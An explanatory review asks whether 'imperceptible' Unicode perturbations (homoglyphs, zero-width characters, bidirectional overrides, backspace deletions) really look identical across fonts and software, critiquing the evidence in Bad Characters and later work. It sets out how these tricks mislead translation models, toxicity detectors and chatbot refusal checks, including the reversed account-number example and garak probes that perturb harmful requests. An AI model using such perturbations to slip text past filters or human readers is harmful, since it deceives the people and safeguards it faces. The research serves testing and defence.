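# Do "imperceptible" Unicode text perturbations look the same in every font and program?

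## How does stored text become what a reader sees?

A Unicode text perturbation is a change to the stored characters of a text, made to alter what a language-processing system, such as a spam filter, translation service or chatbot, does with it. Unicode is the international standard that assigns numbers to characters, from Latin letters to emoji, so that computers can store them. Because it covers so many characters, an attacker has many options. They can replace a Latin letter with its Cyrillic lookalike, insert an invisible character in the middle of a word, or add control characters that rearrange or remove text on display. Researchers usually call these changes "imperceptible" because they expect a person to see the same text as before. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) sorted them into four kinds, and later papers have mostly kept the scheme.

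A computer stores text as numbers, and a chain of software turns the numbers into shapes each time somebody opens the message or page. *How Unicode® Text Makes it to Your Screen* (Hadley, 2023) divides this chain into a layout engine, an engine for text that runs in two directions, a shaping engine, the font and a rasterizer. Each kind of perturbation relies on different parts of the chain to stay hidden.

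### From code points to pixels

Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. Latin a is U+0061, and the euro sign is U+20AC. There are 1,114,112 possible code points. Files store code points as bytes, mostly in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and up to four for other characters. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) compares this system to a dictionary. Software uses the bits to look up the code point, uses the code point to look up the character, and then gets the character's shape from a font.

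A font supplies glyphs, the shapes used to draw characters. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter of the standard that sets out its principles, treats characters as abstract units of writing that carry meaning and leaves glyphs to font makers. A font file holds glyph outlines, a table that maps characters to glyphs, and rules for substituting and positioning glyphs. A word can have more characters than glyphs, or fewer. For example, "office" has six code points, but many fonts have a single joined glyph, called a ligature, for "ffi", and the word takes four glyphs when drawn with it.

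Software stores text in roughly the order in which people type it. For English, that is also the order on the screen, but Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. When a sentence mixes Hebrew with English, the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm places each character according to its inherent direction. Because this is sometimes not enough, the standard also includes bidirectional controls, invisible characters that change the order in which neighbouring characters appear.

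The program next chooses a font. *CSS Fonts Module Level 4*, a specification from the web standards body W3C, describes how a browser does this. A web page usually lists several font families in order of preference. For each character, the browser uses the first family that has a glyph for it. If none does, the browser searches the fonts installed on the machine. Drawing a character in another font because the first has no glyph for it is called font fallback, and it can mix glyphs from two fonts in a single word without anyone having asked for it. W3C warns that the result of the installed-font search can vary between browsers, and the default set of installed fonts also varies by browser, platform and locale.

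If no font has the character, the reader sees a missing-glyph box, usually an empty rectangle or one with a question mark inside. Fonts store this box as glyph 0. Apple's *Character Code/Glyph Mapping Requirements and Recommendations* requires it to be visible and have width. High-Logic, which makes font-editing software, explains that a blank would look like a space, so the user wouldn't know a character was missing. A character that the fonts don't cover is therefore normally conspicuous. Boucher and colleagues give the example of Linear B, an ancient Mycenaean script that fonts for modern languages are unlikely to include.

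Once a font has been chosen, a shaping engine selects and positions the glyphs for a run of text. It forms ligatures, places accents over letters, and gives each Arabic letter the form that suits its position in the word. The main open-source engine is HarfBuzz, which its developers say shapes most text on modern screens; Apple has CoreText and Microsoft has DirectWrite. The result depends on the font, script and language as well as the characters, and HarfBuzz lists all of these as inputs.

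Last, a rasterizer draws the glyph outlines as pixels at the chosen size. Two slightly different outlines may fill the same pixels in small type but different ones in a headline.

### Many strings, one picture, and the reverse

Different sequences of code points can look alike when displayed, sometimes by design. The letter Ü can be stored as a single code point, U+00DC, or as a plain U followed by a combining diaeresis, U+0308, and the standard treats the two as equivalent. Software can remove this duplication by converting one form into the other, which is called normalization. Normalization does not merge lookalikes from different alphabets. Latin o, Cyrillic o and Greek omicron look the same or nearly the same in most fonts, but the Unicode Consortium keeps them as three characters because they belong to different scripts and many older encodings already had separate codes for them.

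Boucher and colleagues give an algorithm that uses display-order controls to produce 2ⁿ⁻¹ different reorderings of a string of n characters, all of which should display alike. For the 26 characters of "Send money to account 1234", that comes to more than 33 million. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) describe the step from encoded text to rendered text as not injective, which means that different stored strings can produce the same image and nobody can work back from it to a unique string.

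One stored string can also produce different pictures on two machines. Emoji are the familiar case, because each vendor designs its own set. Di Cristofaro describes the "face with spiral eyes", which consists of a face with crossed-out eyes (U+1F635), an invisible zero-width joiner (U+200D) and a "dizzy" symbol (U+1F4AB). A phone draws one emoji if its font has a glyph for the combination, and two if it doesn't. Letters vary too, though less dramatically. For example, the customary italic shape of the Cyrillic letter U+043F differs between Russia and Serbia.

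The Unicode Consortium does not regard any of this as a fault. Its standard requires rendering software to make plain text legible according to the intended reading, but states explicitly that the same text is not expected to look the same everywhere. The standard therefore gives attackers no guarantee that a perturbation will look the same in every font and program.

A rendering environment is the combination of font, size, style, text-drawing software, application and operating system that turns stored text into a picture. A claim that two strings look the same is about at least one such environment, even if the person making it doesn't name one.

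### Four kinds of perturbation

A homoglyph is a character whose glyph is the same as, or very like, another character's. If the first a of "paypal" is replaced with the Cyrillic letter U+0430, the word should look unchanged. Whether it does depends mostly on the font, which must contain both letters and draw them alike, though its designer need not do either. If the font has no Cyrillic, the software falls back to another font, whose letter may have a heavier stroke or a different height. Shaping matters less. Layout software groups text by script before shaping it, so the altered word may be processed in three pieces, and any spacing adjustment that the font defines for p next to a may not apply. Finally, the size at which the text is drawn can hide or reveal any remaining difference.

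Invisible characters should draw no glyph and normally take no width. The stored sequence f, o, U+200B, o, l contains a zero-width space but should still appear as "fool". Unicode has display rules for such characters, and common fonts tend to follow them, but Boucher and colleagues concede that the details are up to the font designer, who could give every one of them a visible shape. The result therefore depends again on the font and on fallback. Layout can matter too, because a zero-width space marks a point where a line may break, so a narrow column could split the word there. Some invisible characters are meant to affect shaping. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of GPT models reading source code, points out that the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, keeps apart two characters that a ligature would otherwise join. Inserting it within the "ffi" of "office" may break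 up the ligature, a small but visible change.

A reordering perturbation stores characters in one order and uses bidirectional controls to show them in another. In an example from *Bad Characters*, the stored text is "Send money to account", then the right-to-left override U+202E, then the digits 4321. The override makes the digits run leftwards from the 4, so the reader sees account 1234. Boucher and colleagues call this kind of perturbation font-independent. Its success depends almost entirely on whether the program applies the bidirectional algorithm and treats the particular control as the attacker expects. The control must also draw nothing itself, and in that respect it shares the uncertainties of any other invisible character.

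Deletion controls are characters such as backspace (U+0008) that some programs carry out by removing or overwriting nearby text. An attacker stores c, a, X, backspace, t, hoping that the reader sees "cat". A carriage return can also hide text by returning to the start of the line, so that "Goodbye World" overwrites "Hello". Deletion controls differ from the other perturbations because none of the five parts in Hadley's chain is meant to erase text. They hide text only if the application acts on them before the text reaches a font. *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, the companion website to *Bad Characters*, describes deletions as platform-dependent and gives Python's print function as a setting where they work. A program that does not act on the backspace may pass it to the font like any other character. Microsoft has recommended that fonts map the ASCII control codes, which include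 backspace, to glyph 0, with some exceptions. Glyph 0 is the missing-glyph box, so the reader could see both the X and a rectangle after it.

Altered characters also have to survive copying and sending before they are drawn. Deletions do poorly here because most systems do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker generally has to submit the raw characters directly. Homoglyphs and invisible characters survive better, at least in phone messages. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, tested both kinds over SMS and RCS, a newer messaging standard, and found that they arrived intact and rendered identically on Android and iOS. The test covered only phone messaging, so it doesn't show whether the same is true in browsers, editors or terminals.

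### What the model receives

When a language model takes text as input, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the stored text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words listed in the model's vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has a number, and the model computes with these numbers. The model receives no image of the text, and the steps from display order to pixels happen separately, to show the text to people.

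The four kinds of perturbation change the tokens in somewhat different ways. A word with a Cyrillic letter in it no longer matches its usual entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the tokenizer breaks it into unfamiliar fragments or, in older systems, replaces it with an "unknown" token. An invisible character inside a word has much the same effect. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which used these perturbations against automated fact-checking, describes them as mainly an attack on tokenization and reports that they often hit the words that mattered most to a claim, such as names and main verbs. Many newer tokenizers work on raw bytes and can represent any character, so they need no unknown token. They still produce a different sequence for the altered word, because the Latin a is one byte in UTF-8 and its Cyrillic lookalike is two.

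With reordering and deletion, the model may recognise every word and still process a different text from the one the reader sees, because it receives the characters in stored order, including the X that the backspace was meant to hide.

People recognise the Cyrillic letter as an a because it looks like one. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) observed that neural language systems generally had no built-in measure of visual similarity between characters, which they handled as separate units or as numerical codes with random starting values. In such a system, Latin a starts out no closer to Cyrillic а than to q. Code points don't encode visual similarity, but a model can learn some resemblances from training data in which people use them, and a model that works from a screenshot receives the pixels a person would see.

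Boucher and colleagues gave the bank-transfer sentence, with its override, to an English-to-French translation system. On screen the English reads "Send money to account 1234", but the system returned "Envoyer de l'argent au compte 4321", a fluent sentence with the wrong account number.

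## What did the first study mean by imperceptible, and what did it check?

The bank-transfer attack depends on the reader seeing account 1234. Boucher and colleagues call such changes imperceptible, and researchers have since adopted their term for several other attacks and testing tools. Boucher and colleagues presented their perturbations as the first attacks on modern language-processing models that people could not perceive and that preserved the text's meaning. Earlier attacks used misspellings or paraphrases, which a reader could spot.

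Two months earlier, *Fall of Giants* (2021) had used zero-width characters to mislead machine-learning services. It identified 24 such characters and argued that people cannot perceive them because their width is zero. Boucher and colleagues went further by bringing four kinds of perturbation under one definition. They reported that a single change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three could break most models. Those results are for systems from 2021, but the definition is still used.

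### A definition with two conditions

Under the definition, a change to a text's encoding is imperceptible if a "standards-compliant rendering engine" shows no visual difference between the altered text and the original, or if the difference is subtle enough to "go unnoticed by the average human reader using common fonts".

A computer can test the same-picture condition without human readers, by comparing two pictures pixel by pixel. Let x be the original text, p(x) the perturbed text, and R(x) the picture that a rendering environment produces from x. The condition holds if R(p(x)) = R(x). If it holds, nobody can tell the two texts apart by looking at them in that environment, even side by side.

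Checking the unnoticed condition requires human readers. The wording does not specify whether they have the original for comparison, how long they look, or whether they know that something may be wrong. Each could change the result. A reader might easily spot a Cyrillic а with a slightly heavier stroke next to a Latin a but miss it when reading an email.

The same-picture condition also mentions a rendering engine but no font, and an engine that follows the Unicode standard can still draw a visible mark that the font supplies. It is also unclear whether one compliant engine is enough or whether every such engine must produce the same picture. Success in one engine is easy to establish, but it is of limited use to an attacker who doesn't know what software the victim has. The standard doesn't guarantee success in every engine, which would be a much stronger claim.

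Boucher and colleagues propose two ways to test the unnoticed condition without human readers. The tester could check whether a computer-vision model can distinguish the two pictures, or set a maximum pixel-wise difference between them. They name no model or threshold for this purpose and report no results from either method.

The pixel limit is hard to apply. It could cap the largest change at any single pixel, but in black text on a white page, moving a thin stroke sideways by one pixel turns some white pixels black, which is the largest change possible, even though a reader may see no difference. It could instead cap the total change across the picture, but then a long text with a tiny difference in every letter could fail while a short text with one obviously wrong letter passed. A vision model has a different weakness, because its output depends on its training. A model trained to recognise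 letters has learned to ignore many differences in shape that a person might notice.

The 2021 paper reports no test with readers, either in its body or in its appendices, which contain model scores, example translations and two algorithms. Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), repeats the definition and adds experiments on search engines. Its chapter on these attacks has no reader test either, and the contents list shows the same kinds of material in its appendix. The claim that average readers would notice nothing therefore rests on the researchers' own judgement.

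The paper offers readers some demonstrations. It opens by asking whether a Latin x and a Cyrillic х look the same, and its title contains 1,000 invisible characters. A reader who agrees that the title looks normal has seen only one file in one program. In the thesis, Boucher invites readers to copy the title into a tool that lists the hidden characters, and warns that some PDF viewers remove them before drawing the page. Apple's Preview 11.0 kept them. The demonstration therefore depends on the software, though in the viewers where it fails, the characters are missing rather than visible.

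### The evidence for each kind of perturbation

Boucher and colleagues concede that font designers ultimately decide how invisible characters appear, but write that these characters are typically not font-specific. The researchers rely on the few fonts that dominate modern computing to follow the intent of the Unicode standard.

To decide which characters count as invisible, they used the glyphs in GNU Unifont, a free font. They chose it because it covers much of Unicode, comes with common operating systems and resembles other common fonts. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a reference font, but they report no comparison with other fonts to support the resemblance. The experiments used only three invisible characters: the zero-width space, the zero-width non-joiner and the zero-width joiner. The general claim is therefore based on three characters in one font and an expectation about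 the rest. The project website's generator page, *Imperceptible Perturbations*, makes a weaker claim, that invisible characters and homoglyphs "should be compatible" with most software that supports Unicode.

Boucher and colleagues accept that homoglyphs depend on the font. They took their pairs from the Unicode Consortium, which publishes two lists. The confusables list contains characters that people are likely to mistake for one another, even if their glyphs differ a little. The shorter "intentional" list contains characters that the Consortium intends to be homoglyphs, so fonts should draw them with the same glyph. The paper cites the intentional list for its experiments. That was the more careful choice, but the list doesn't show how any particular font draws these characters.

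The study also compared Unicode's lists with the shapes in Unifont. It ran an image of every glyph through VGG16, an image-recognition network that turns a picture into a series of numbers, and grouped glyphs whose numbers were close. With good tuning, the groups were similar to Unicode's lists, though the study gives no figure for the agreement. This is the closest it came to using a vision model as a judge. The test compares single glyphs in one font, so it can't establish that two whole sentences look the same in another font.

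Their website goes further than the paper. According to *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, an attacker can freely swap a character for any of its homoglyphs "in most fonts", but the site gives no count of fonts. For a later search-engine experiment in his thesis, Boucher replaced every character with a randomly chosen homoglyph, then added a second version with homoglyphs he selected by hand to minimise visual artifacts. This suggests that some of the random homoglyphs didn't look right, and that the choice needs more care than the website implies.

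Boucher and colleagues report that their general method of reordering text, which swaps two neighbouring pieces, worked in Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome. The method uses ten control characters, while the bank-transfer example needs only one override. To display "ab", the attacker stores b before a and surrounds both with a right-to-left override, so that a appears first. Further controls isolate each piece, which keeps the characters inside a longer piece in their proper order, and the outermost controls stop the swap from disturbing the rest of the sentence.

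They admit that programs sometimes treat particular control sequences differently, but say that most mature systems behave alike. They name only one system in which they tried the method. On the website, the generator page describes the reordering algorithm as specific to a rendering engine, while the main page says that well-made reorderings will display correctly on most modern platforms. These statements are compatible, because the general trick may work widely even if this ten-character recipe is documented in only one engine. A result from Chromium doesn't establish what a terminal or an older email program would show.

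The claims about deletions have the least support. Boucher and colleagues write that deletions are independent of fonts, because Unicode does not allow glyphs for backspace, delete and carriage return. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's advice to map most such codes to the missing-glyph box. They also write that deletions are generally independent of the platform, because implementations vary little. They name no program in which they checked this, and their own website calls deletions platform-dependent.

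The paper and the website can be reconciled if the paper means that programs which act on a backspace all do so in the same way, and the website is about how many programs act on it at all. But the paper's statement would then not help an attacker who wants to know whether the extra letters will show.

The thesis contains both views. Boucher repeats that deletions are generally platform independent and traces the controls back to teletype machines and punched tape. Later in the same chapter, when describing the search-engine experiments, he says that deletions produced visual artifacts in most web browsers during testing and that attackers would probably avoid them. He doesn't list the browsers. Still, he and his co-workers saw the artifacts themselves, so this observation should count for more than the general statement.

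It also weakens one of the 2021 paper's main examples, in which backspaces hide extra letters in the insult "You are a coward and a fool." A toxic-comment detector rated the altered sentence 8.2% toxic, down from 96.8%. People often read such comments in a browser. If the browser ignored the backspaces, they would see something like "You akre aq Acoward and a fovJol", possibly with boxes in it.

### What the OCR experiment shows about appearance

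One experiment in *Bad Characters* gives indirect evidence about how the altered text looked. In it, Boucher and colleagues tested a defence based on optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text from an image. If a perturbation changes the stored characters but not how the text looks, a system can render the incoming text as an image, read it back with OCR, and pass the result to the model.

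They tested this defence on adversarial sentences they had already made against an English-to-French translation model, 500 for each kind of perturbation. A Python program first resolved the control sequences. Pillow, an image library, then drew the sentence in Unifont. Tesseract, an open-source OCR program they had fine-tuned on Unifont, read the image, and its output went to the translation model. The defence stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of the homoglyph attacks.

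If every homoglyph had exactly the same pixels as the letter it replaced, the original and altered sentences would produce the same picture. Tesseract should then return the same text for both, whether or not it read the picture correctly, and no homoglyph attack could have survived. Boucher and colleagues also report that Tesseract misread homoglyphs more often than unaltered text. At least some homoglyphs must therefore have looked different in Unifont, their chosen reference font, even though the pairs came from Unicode's stricter list.

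Tesseract misread some unaltered sentences, and the defence lowered the model's score on clean text by 6.2% on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. These mistakes can't explain why homoglyphs fared worse, because Tesseract would make the same mistakes on two identical pictures.

These homoglyphs fail the same-picture condition in the reference font. They may still meet the unnoticed condition, since Tesseract could misread a character because of a difference of a few pixels that no reader would notice. The experiment can't show whether they do, because it measured only translation scores and OCR errors.

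The perfect result for invisible characters is encouraging but less conclusive than it looks, because OCR software is designed to recognise letters despite variations in shape and spacing, and can therefore produce the same text from two different pictures. The result suggests that the three zero-width characters, drawn by Pillow in Unifont, left no marks that Tesseract read as text. Tesseract could have missed a slightly wider gap between two letters.

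The published algorithm applies the bidirectional rules and carries out deletions before it draws anything. Pillow therefore received reordered characters already in display order, and it never received the backspaces or the letters they were meant to hide. The experiment shows that a short program can recover the text that the attacker wanted people to see. It doesn't show whether a browser, an editor or Pillow on its own would display that text.

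### Does the number of changes matter?

In these experiments, the attacker had a budget, the number of changes allowed. An invisible character, a homoglyph, a swap, or a letter followed by a backspace each counted as one change. Most experiments stopped at five changes, and a comparison with older attacks used ten. Boucher and colleagues write that the attacker could increase the budget arbitrarily "without visual effect". In the thesis, Boucher calls the budget effectively free and contrasts text with images, where people notice if an attacker changes the pixels too much.

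The claim follows from the same-picture condition if each new change leaves the picture exactly as it was, whatever other changes the text already contains. But changes that rarely matter alone can have a visible effect together. A single zero-width space gives a word only one extra place to break across lines. In the thesis experiments, Boucher put one between every pair of characters, so a narrow column could break any word anywhere.

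The claim does not follow from the unnoticed condition. As a made-up example, suppose a reader has a 2% chance of noticing each homoglyph, independent of the others. The chance of noticing at least one of n homoglyphs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for five and 64% for fifty. Real chances wouldn't be independent. A cluster of odd letters might stand out more than the formula implies, and a text with every letter replaced might just look like an unfamiliar font. But there is no reason to expect that the number of changes doesn't matter.

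Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, altered homework questions so that chatbots would answer them wrongly. In a preliminary trial, they replaced nearly all the characters in one question and found that it became hard for people to read, although popular chatbots still answered it correctly. This shows that homoglyphs in general can't be substituted without limit and remain imperceptible. It is little evidence about the closest pairs, because the trial used a looser range of homoglyphs than Unicode's intentional list.

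The 2021 experiments couldn't have revealed such an effect. Boucher and colleagues measured the model's output and running time at each budget, but they didn't measure the rendered text.

### How later attacks and tools used the definition

Some later work adopted both the method and the label. *Fact-Saboteurs* credits Boucher and colleagues with producing "indistinguishable" sentences and limits only the total number of changes. "Indistinguishable" is stronger than the original definition, which also allows visible differences that readers overlook.

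TextAttack, a software library for testing language models against attacks, includes an implementation of the 2021 method. Its documentation calls all four kinds of perturbation imperceptible. Attacks in the library can have constraints, which are conditions that every altered text must satisfy, but this one has none. It accepts any homoglyph in its table and any backspace, without drawing the text to check how it looks. By default it uses homoglyphs, which the original paper describes as font-specific.

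The maintainers of garak, a tool that probes chatbots for weaknesses, merged a code contribution with a similar feature on 12 December 2025. In *probe*, Har1sh-k (2025) described the perturbations as "imperceptible and structurally tricky". The feature makes one change to a harmful request by default and uses all four kinds of perturbation, to test whether the chatbot will still refuse. The documentation says that the altered requests should remain "semantically equivalent" to the originals, but it describes no check on appearance. Garak sends its requests straight to a model, so a visible backspace would not spoil the test, but a successful result wouldn't show that the request could have deceived a person. The description of an older homoglyph test in garak claims only that the replacement characters are "visually similar".

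*What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, the 2024 study of GPT models and source code, drops the allowance for subtle differences. It aims for "true imperceptibility", which it defines as code that is visually and semantically indistinguishable from the original. It also rejects the confusables list, because how similar its pairs look depends on the font and on personal judgement, and keeps only the intentional pairs.

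The study did not support its stricter claim with stricter evidence. It states that each perturbation "is rendered identically to the clean code" but reports no test in an editor or with readers. The intentional list can't substitute for such tests, because the OCR experiment had already found visible differences among such pairs in Unifont. The study also allowed far larger budgets than its predecessor, up to 100% of the characters. At that level, its deletion attack stores an extra letter "a" and a backspace before every character of the program. An editor that ignored the backspaces would show a stray "a" before each character.

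The study's reordering attack may also have been visible. As described, the attacker reverses part of the code and puts a right-to-left override, U+202E, at both ends of it. A second override does not cancel the first, and Boucher and colleagues close theirs with a different character, U+202C. If the researchers followed their description literally, anything after the reversed part on the same line would also run backwards. Opening a few samples in a code editor would have shown whether this happened.

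Alexander and colleagues relaxed the standard. They wanted questions that looked similar to the originals and that students could read easily. They judged the homoglyphs by eye and noted that some, including one of their candidates for the digit 7, look quite different from the character they replace. They then preferred characters that people could read but the chatbots failed to recognise, so their goal, in the terms used here, was legible text. They also claim that people would not notice their small changes, but they report no test with students.

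Their method also changes the visible question. In a well-known puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. The student reads a puzzle about a 6-gallon jug, while the chatbot fails to recognise the character and falls back on the familiar version with 8. Anyone who compared the new question with the textbook would see the difference immediately. The method works for the teacher only if the false 6 passes for an ordinary 6 and the student copies the question into a chatbot without retyping it.

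The chatbot's answer can also reveal the change. When Alexander and colleagues replaced one digit in a question about a series of fractions, ChatGPT solved the wrong problem, as they had hoped. But its answer began with a remark that a couple of the symbols didn't seem to have rendered correctly.

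## Do homoglyphs look identical in the fonts people use?

Researchers who attack language models with homoglyphs have mostly taken them from Unicode's lists or picked them by eye, and few have checked how they look in more than one font. Three projects from 2026 did some of this checking, but their figures seem to conflict at first. In one, between 19% and 52% of a set of letter pairs were drawn identically, depending on the font. In another, only 3.5% of 1,418 pairs from Unicode's list reached a fairly lenient similarity score. The third found 2,402 pairs that could be mistaken for one another in at least one of three browsers, but only 400 in all three. Yet people who write about homoglyphs often describe the Cyrillic letters а, е, о, р and с as identical to Latin a, e, o, p and c in nearly every font.

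All of this can be true, because the projects tested different letters and set different standards for a match.

### Scores for likeness

The strictest test is the same-picture condition, which requires two characters to produce identical images in the same font, at the same size and with the same software. It needs no threshold, but a pair fails whether the images differ by one grey pixel or a whole stroke. Most researchers therefore also compute a similarity score, and the choice of score affects which pairs count as homoglyphs.

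Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, study watermarks that hide a signal in finished text by replacing some of its letters with homoglyphs. To find out which replacements are visible, they draw each character and its substitute and measure the normalized difference in ink, where 0 means identical outlines. They count a substitute as invisible to the eye if the difference is 0.02 or less. This measure does not reflect where the ink differs. A slightly heavier stroke all round a letter could get the same score as a missing dot, though a reader would probably notice the missing dot first.

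Pixel overlap measures how much ink two glyphs share. A common version, intersection over union, divides the number of pixels with ink in both pictures by the number with ink in either. Identical glyphs score 1. Thin strokes can score low after even a small shift. If a vertical stroke two pixels wide moves one pixel sideways, the two pictures share one column of ink out of three, so the score drops to a third.

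Overlap can also overstate how similar two characters look. *BERT-Defense* (2021), a method for recovering the meaning of deliberately altered text, compares 30,000 characters with the Latin letters and digits. It crops each glyph, scales it to fit a 30-by-30-pixel square, tries the Latin letter in five sizes and in all eight rotations and reflections, and keeps the best match. Allowing rotations and reflections is reasonable for guessing which letter a writer meant, since people sometimes write with upside-down letters for fun. But p turned upside down is close to d, and no reader would confuse the two in a word.

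Engineers often use the structural similarity index, or SSIM, to judge how much compression has damaged a photograph. As *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) sets out, it compares brightness, contrast and structure inside a small window, often 11 pixels across, that moves over both pictures. With the usual choice of constants, the score for one window is:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)]

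Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two pictures inside the window. The variances σ₁² and σ₂² measure contrast, and the covariance σ₁₂ is high when light and dark fall in the same places. The small constants c and d keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for the whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

SSIM works less well for letters than for photographs. Two blank windows match perfectly, so the white space around a letter raises the average score. If a thin stroke moves slightly, the covariance falls and lowers the score, even if no reader would see the shift. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) found that the index can give unexpected or invalid results for real photographs as well as in simple cases.

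Most of the figures from confusable-vision, an open-source project by a developer who publishes as paultendo, are based on SSIM. The project has since moved away from SSIM. In *RaySpace*, paultendo says one reason was that it gave too little weight to small features. A letter with a dot and the same letter without one might score 0.85, well above the 0.7 that the project treats as high risk.

The replacement, RaySpace, compares font outlines without drawing pixels. It sends 50 parallel lines through a glyph at each of 36 angles. For each line, it records how often and where the line crosses the outline, the angle of each crossing, and the distance to the opposite side of the stroke. Two glyphs with the same curves have a RaySpace distance of zero. The distance between Latin o and Cyrillic о is 0.000 in Tahoma and Arial but 0.020 in Helvetica, where the curves differ slightly.

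Comparing outlines doesn't show whether such a difference would appear on screen, because slightly different curves may fill the same pixels in small type. RaySpace also found 61,663 lookalike pairs, while an older geometric method had found 41,680. paultendo is confident that the extra pairs are genuine because they pass the older method when it scores them directly. This shows that the two algorithms agree, but neither has been checked against what readers see.

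Many of these methods crop two glyphs and scale them to the same size before comparing them, which discards size differences that a reader would use. In *When shape similarity lies*, paultendo remeasured the ink of 2,203 scored pairs before any rescaling. In 254 pairs (11.5%), one character was more than twice as wide or as tall as the other. The Chinese character 丄 scored 0.852 against Latin l because each is mostly a vertical stroke once it fills the same square, but at its natural size 丄 is 8.8 times as wide. The subscript ₄ scored 0.936 against an ordinary 4, although it is about half the height.

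The problem was much smaller for pairs from Unicode's own list, affecting 70 of 1,341 (5.2%), but it affected 43.5% of a small set of Chinese and Korean characters. The cut-off of two is lenient for judging whether a change is imperceptible. paultendo chose it so that "rn", which is 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide as "m", would still count as a lookalike. Only 53.4% of all the pairs were within 25% of each other in width. Some of the smaller differences may mean little, because a thin "l" is only a few pixels wide on the 64-pixel canvas and one extra pixel changes the ratio a lot.

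Cropping also removes a character's vertical position on the line. Many fonts use nearly the same shape for a comma and a closing single quotation mark, so the two can look identical after cropping.

### What Unicode's list records

Much of this work starts from the confusables list. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by paultendo, describes a version that maps 6,565 characters to lookalikes.

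The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes how the list was compiled. Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts to find characters that shared a glyph, and Mark Davis later did the same with fonts on Windows and the Macintosh. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies contributed more lists, with help from native speakers of languages in different writing systems. The Consortium then examined the candidates in a set of common fonts, including the interface fonts of the major operating systems.

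It removed a pair only if the two characters were always distinct at common sizes, "both within and across fonts". A pair therefore stays on the list even if the characters look alike in just one font, or only when they come from two different fonts. The published list doesn't record which fonts those were.

Some pairs are on the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters even though they weren't found to look identical in any font. To keep the list simple to use, the Consortium made it transitive, so if X is confusable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is confusable with Z. The Coptic letter ⲥ is listed as confusable with Latin c because both are confusable with a Greek form of sigma. The Consortium also treats the Turkish dotless ı as equivalent to i because the two look the same under an acute accent, although the missing dot is obvious without one. It acknowledges that its test is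 sometimes too inclusive. This suits the test's purpose of catching deceptive names, such as a web address that imitates a bank's, because a registry can review false alarms. But an attacker who assumes that every listed pair looks identical will make some visible changes.

The shorter intentional list, which *Bad Characters* used, has a stronger basis. It contains characters whose glyphs "would probably be designed to be identical in shape" if a typeface harmonized its alphabets. But this is only an expectation about designers, and it doesn't cover a font whose Greek and Latin letters were drawn by different people.

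The confusables list also leaves out many lookalikes. paultendo's *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* reports a search of 23,317 letters and numbers outside the list, of which 793 scored at least 0.7 against a Latin letter or digit. Nearly half of the 793 resembled l, i or j, as one would expect from a method that scales every glyph to fill a square. According to the Consortium, Unicode's data on equivalent characters were one source of candidates for the list, and the candidates were then checked visually. This contradicts the post's claim that the list was derived from those data and not from how characters look.

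### Three measurements from 2026

Nemecek and colleagues tested the 21 pairs of letters that have the same name and case in two of the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek alphabets, which they call letter twins. For example, Unicode names both Latin a and Cyrillic а "small letter a". The researchers drew each letter alone at 48 pixels, using the same font for both members of a pair, and checked whether the images were identical. In the three fonts that included every letter, between 4 and 11 of the 21 pairs (19% to 52%) were identical.

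Three fonts are too few to establish what is typical, but they are enough to show that homoglyphs don't always match. This result is also the clearest of the three because the test needs no similarity threshold. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that "visually identical" is meaningful only for a named font.

They also measured all the substitutes that a watermark could use, not just the twins. These include mathematical and full-width versions of ordinary letters, and letters from other alphabets. In a set of fonts meant to represent a typical reader's device, the average ink difference was between 0.60 and 0.65 for every kind of substitute. When they used only the closest substitute for each character, the average for English fell from 0.62 to 0.14, still seven times their threshold for invisibility.

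They then used a fuller set of fonts and looked only at swaps between alphabets. Substitutes under the 0.02 threshold accounted for 13.2% of the hidden information that such swaps can carry in English, 2.8% in Russian, and 0.2% in Bengali and Arabic. They chose the threshold themselves and report that the results are stable only over a narrow range around it. They ran no study with human readers, so nobody knows at what value people start to see a difference.

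The confusable-vision project tested many more fonts. It used SSIM to score 1,418 pairs from the confusables list across 230 fonts that come with macOS. At least one font covered the characters in 1,341 of the pairs. Only 49 pairs, or 3.5% of the 1,418, scored 0.7 or more.

That figure needs care, because 0.7 is a low threshold for calling two pictures the same, and the scores can also be too low. According to paultendo, Latin a and Cyrillic а scored only 0.41, although they share identical outlines in most sans-serif fonts. Small differences in smoothing and in alignment to the pixel grid, which paultendo blames for the low score, can't fully explain it. If one program draws identical outlines at the same size and position, the pixels are identical and SSIM is exactly 1. The pictures must have differed in some other way, perhaps because the letters came from different fonts or because 0.41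 is an average over many fonts.

The project's later figures are quite different. In *Your font choice is a security decision*, paultendo reports that 239 of the 282 pairs that could be scored in Arial score at least 0.7. The count is 196 of 222 for Tahoma, a "danger rate" of 88%, and 108 of 216 for Courier New. These rates come from a different set of 903 pairs, most of which appear to be the 793 characters from the earlier search. Those characters were included because they scored at least 0.7 somewhere, which partly explains the high rates. The rates are still useful for comparing fonts, and they vary widely. In Zapfino, a calligraphic font, only 6 of 109 pairs score at least 0.7.

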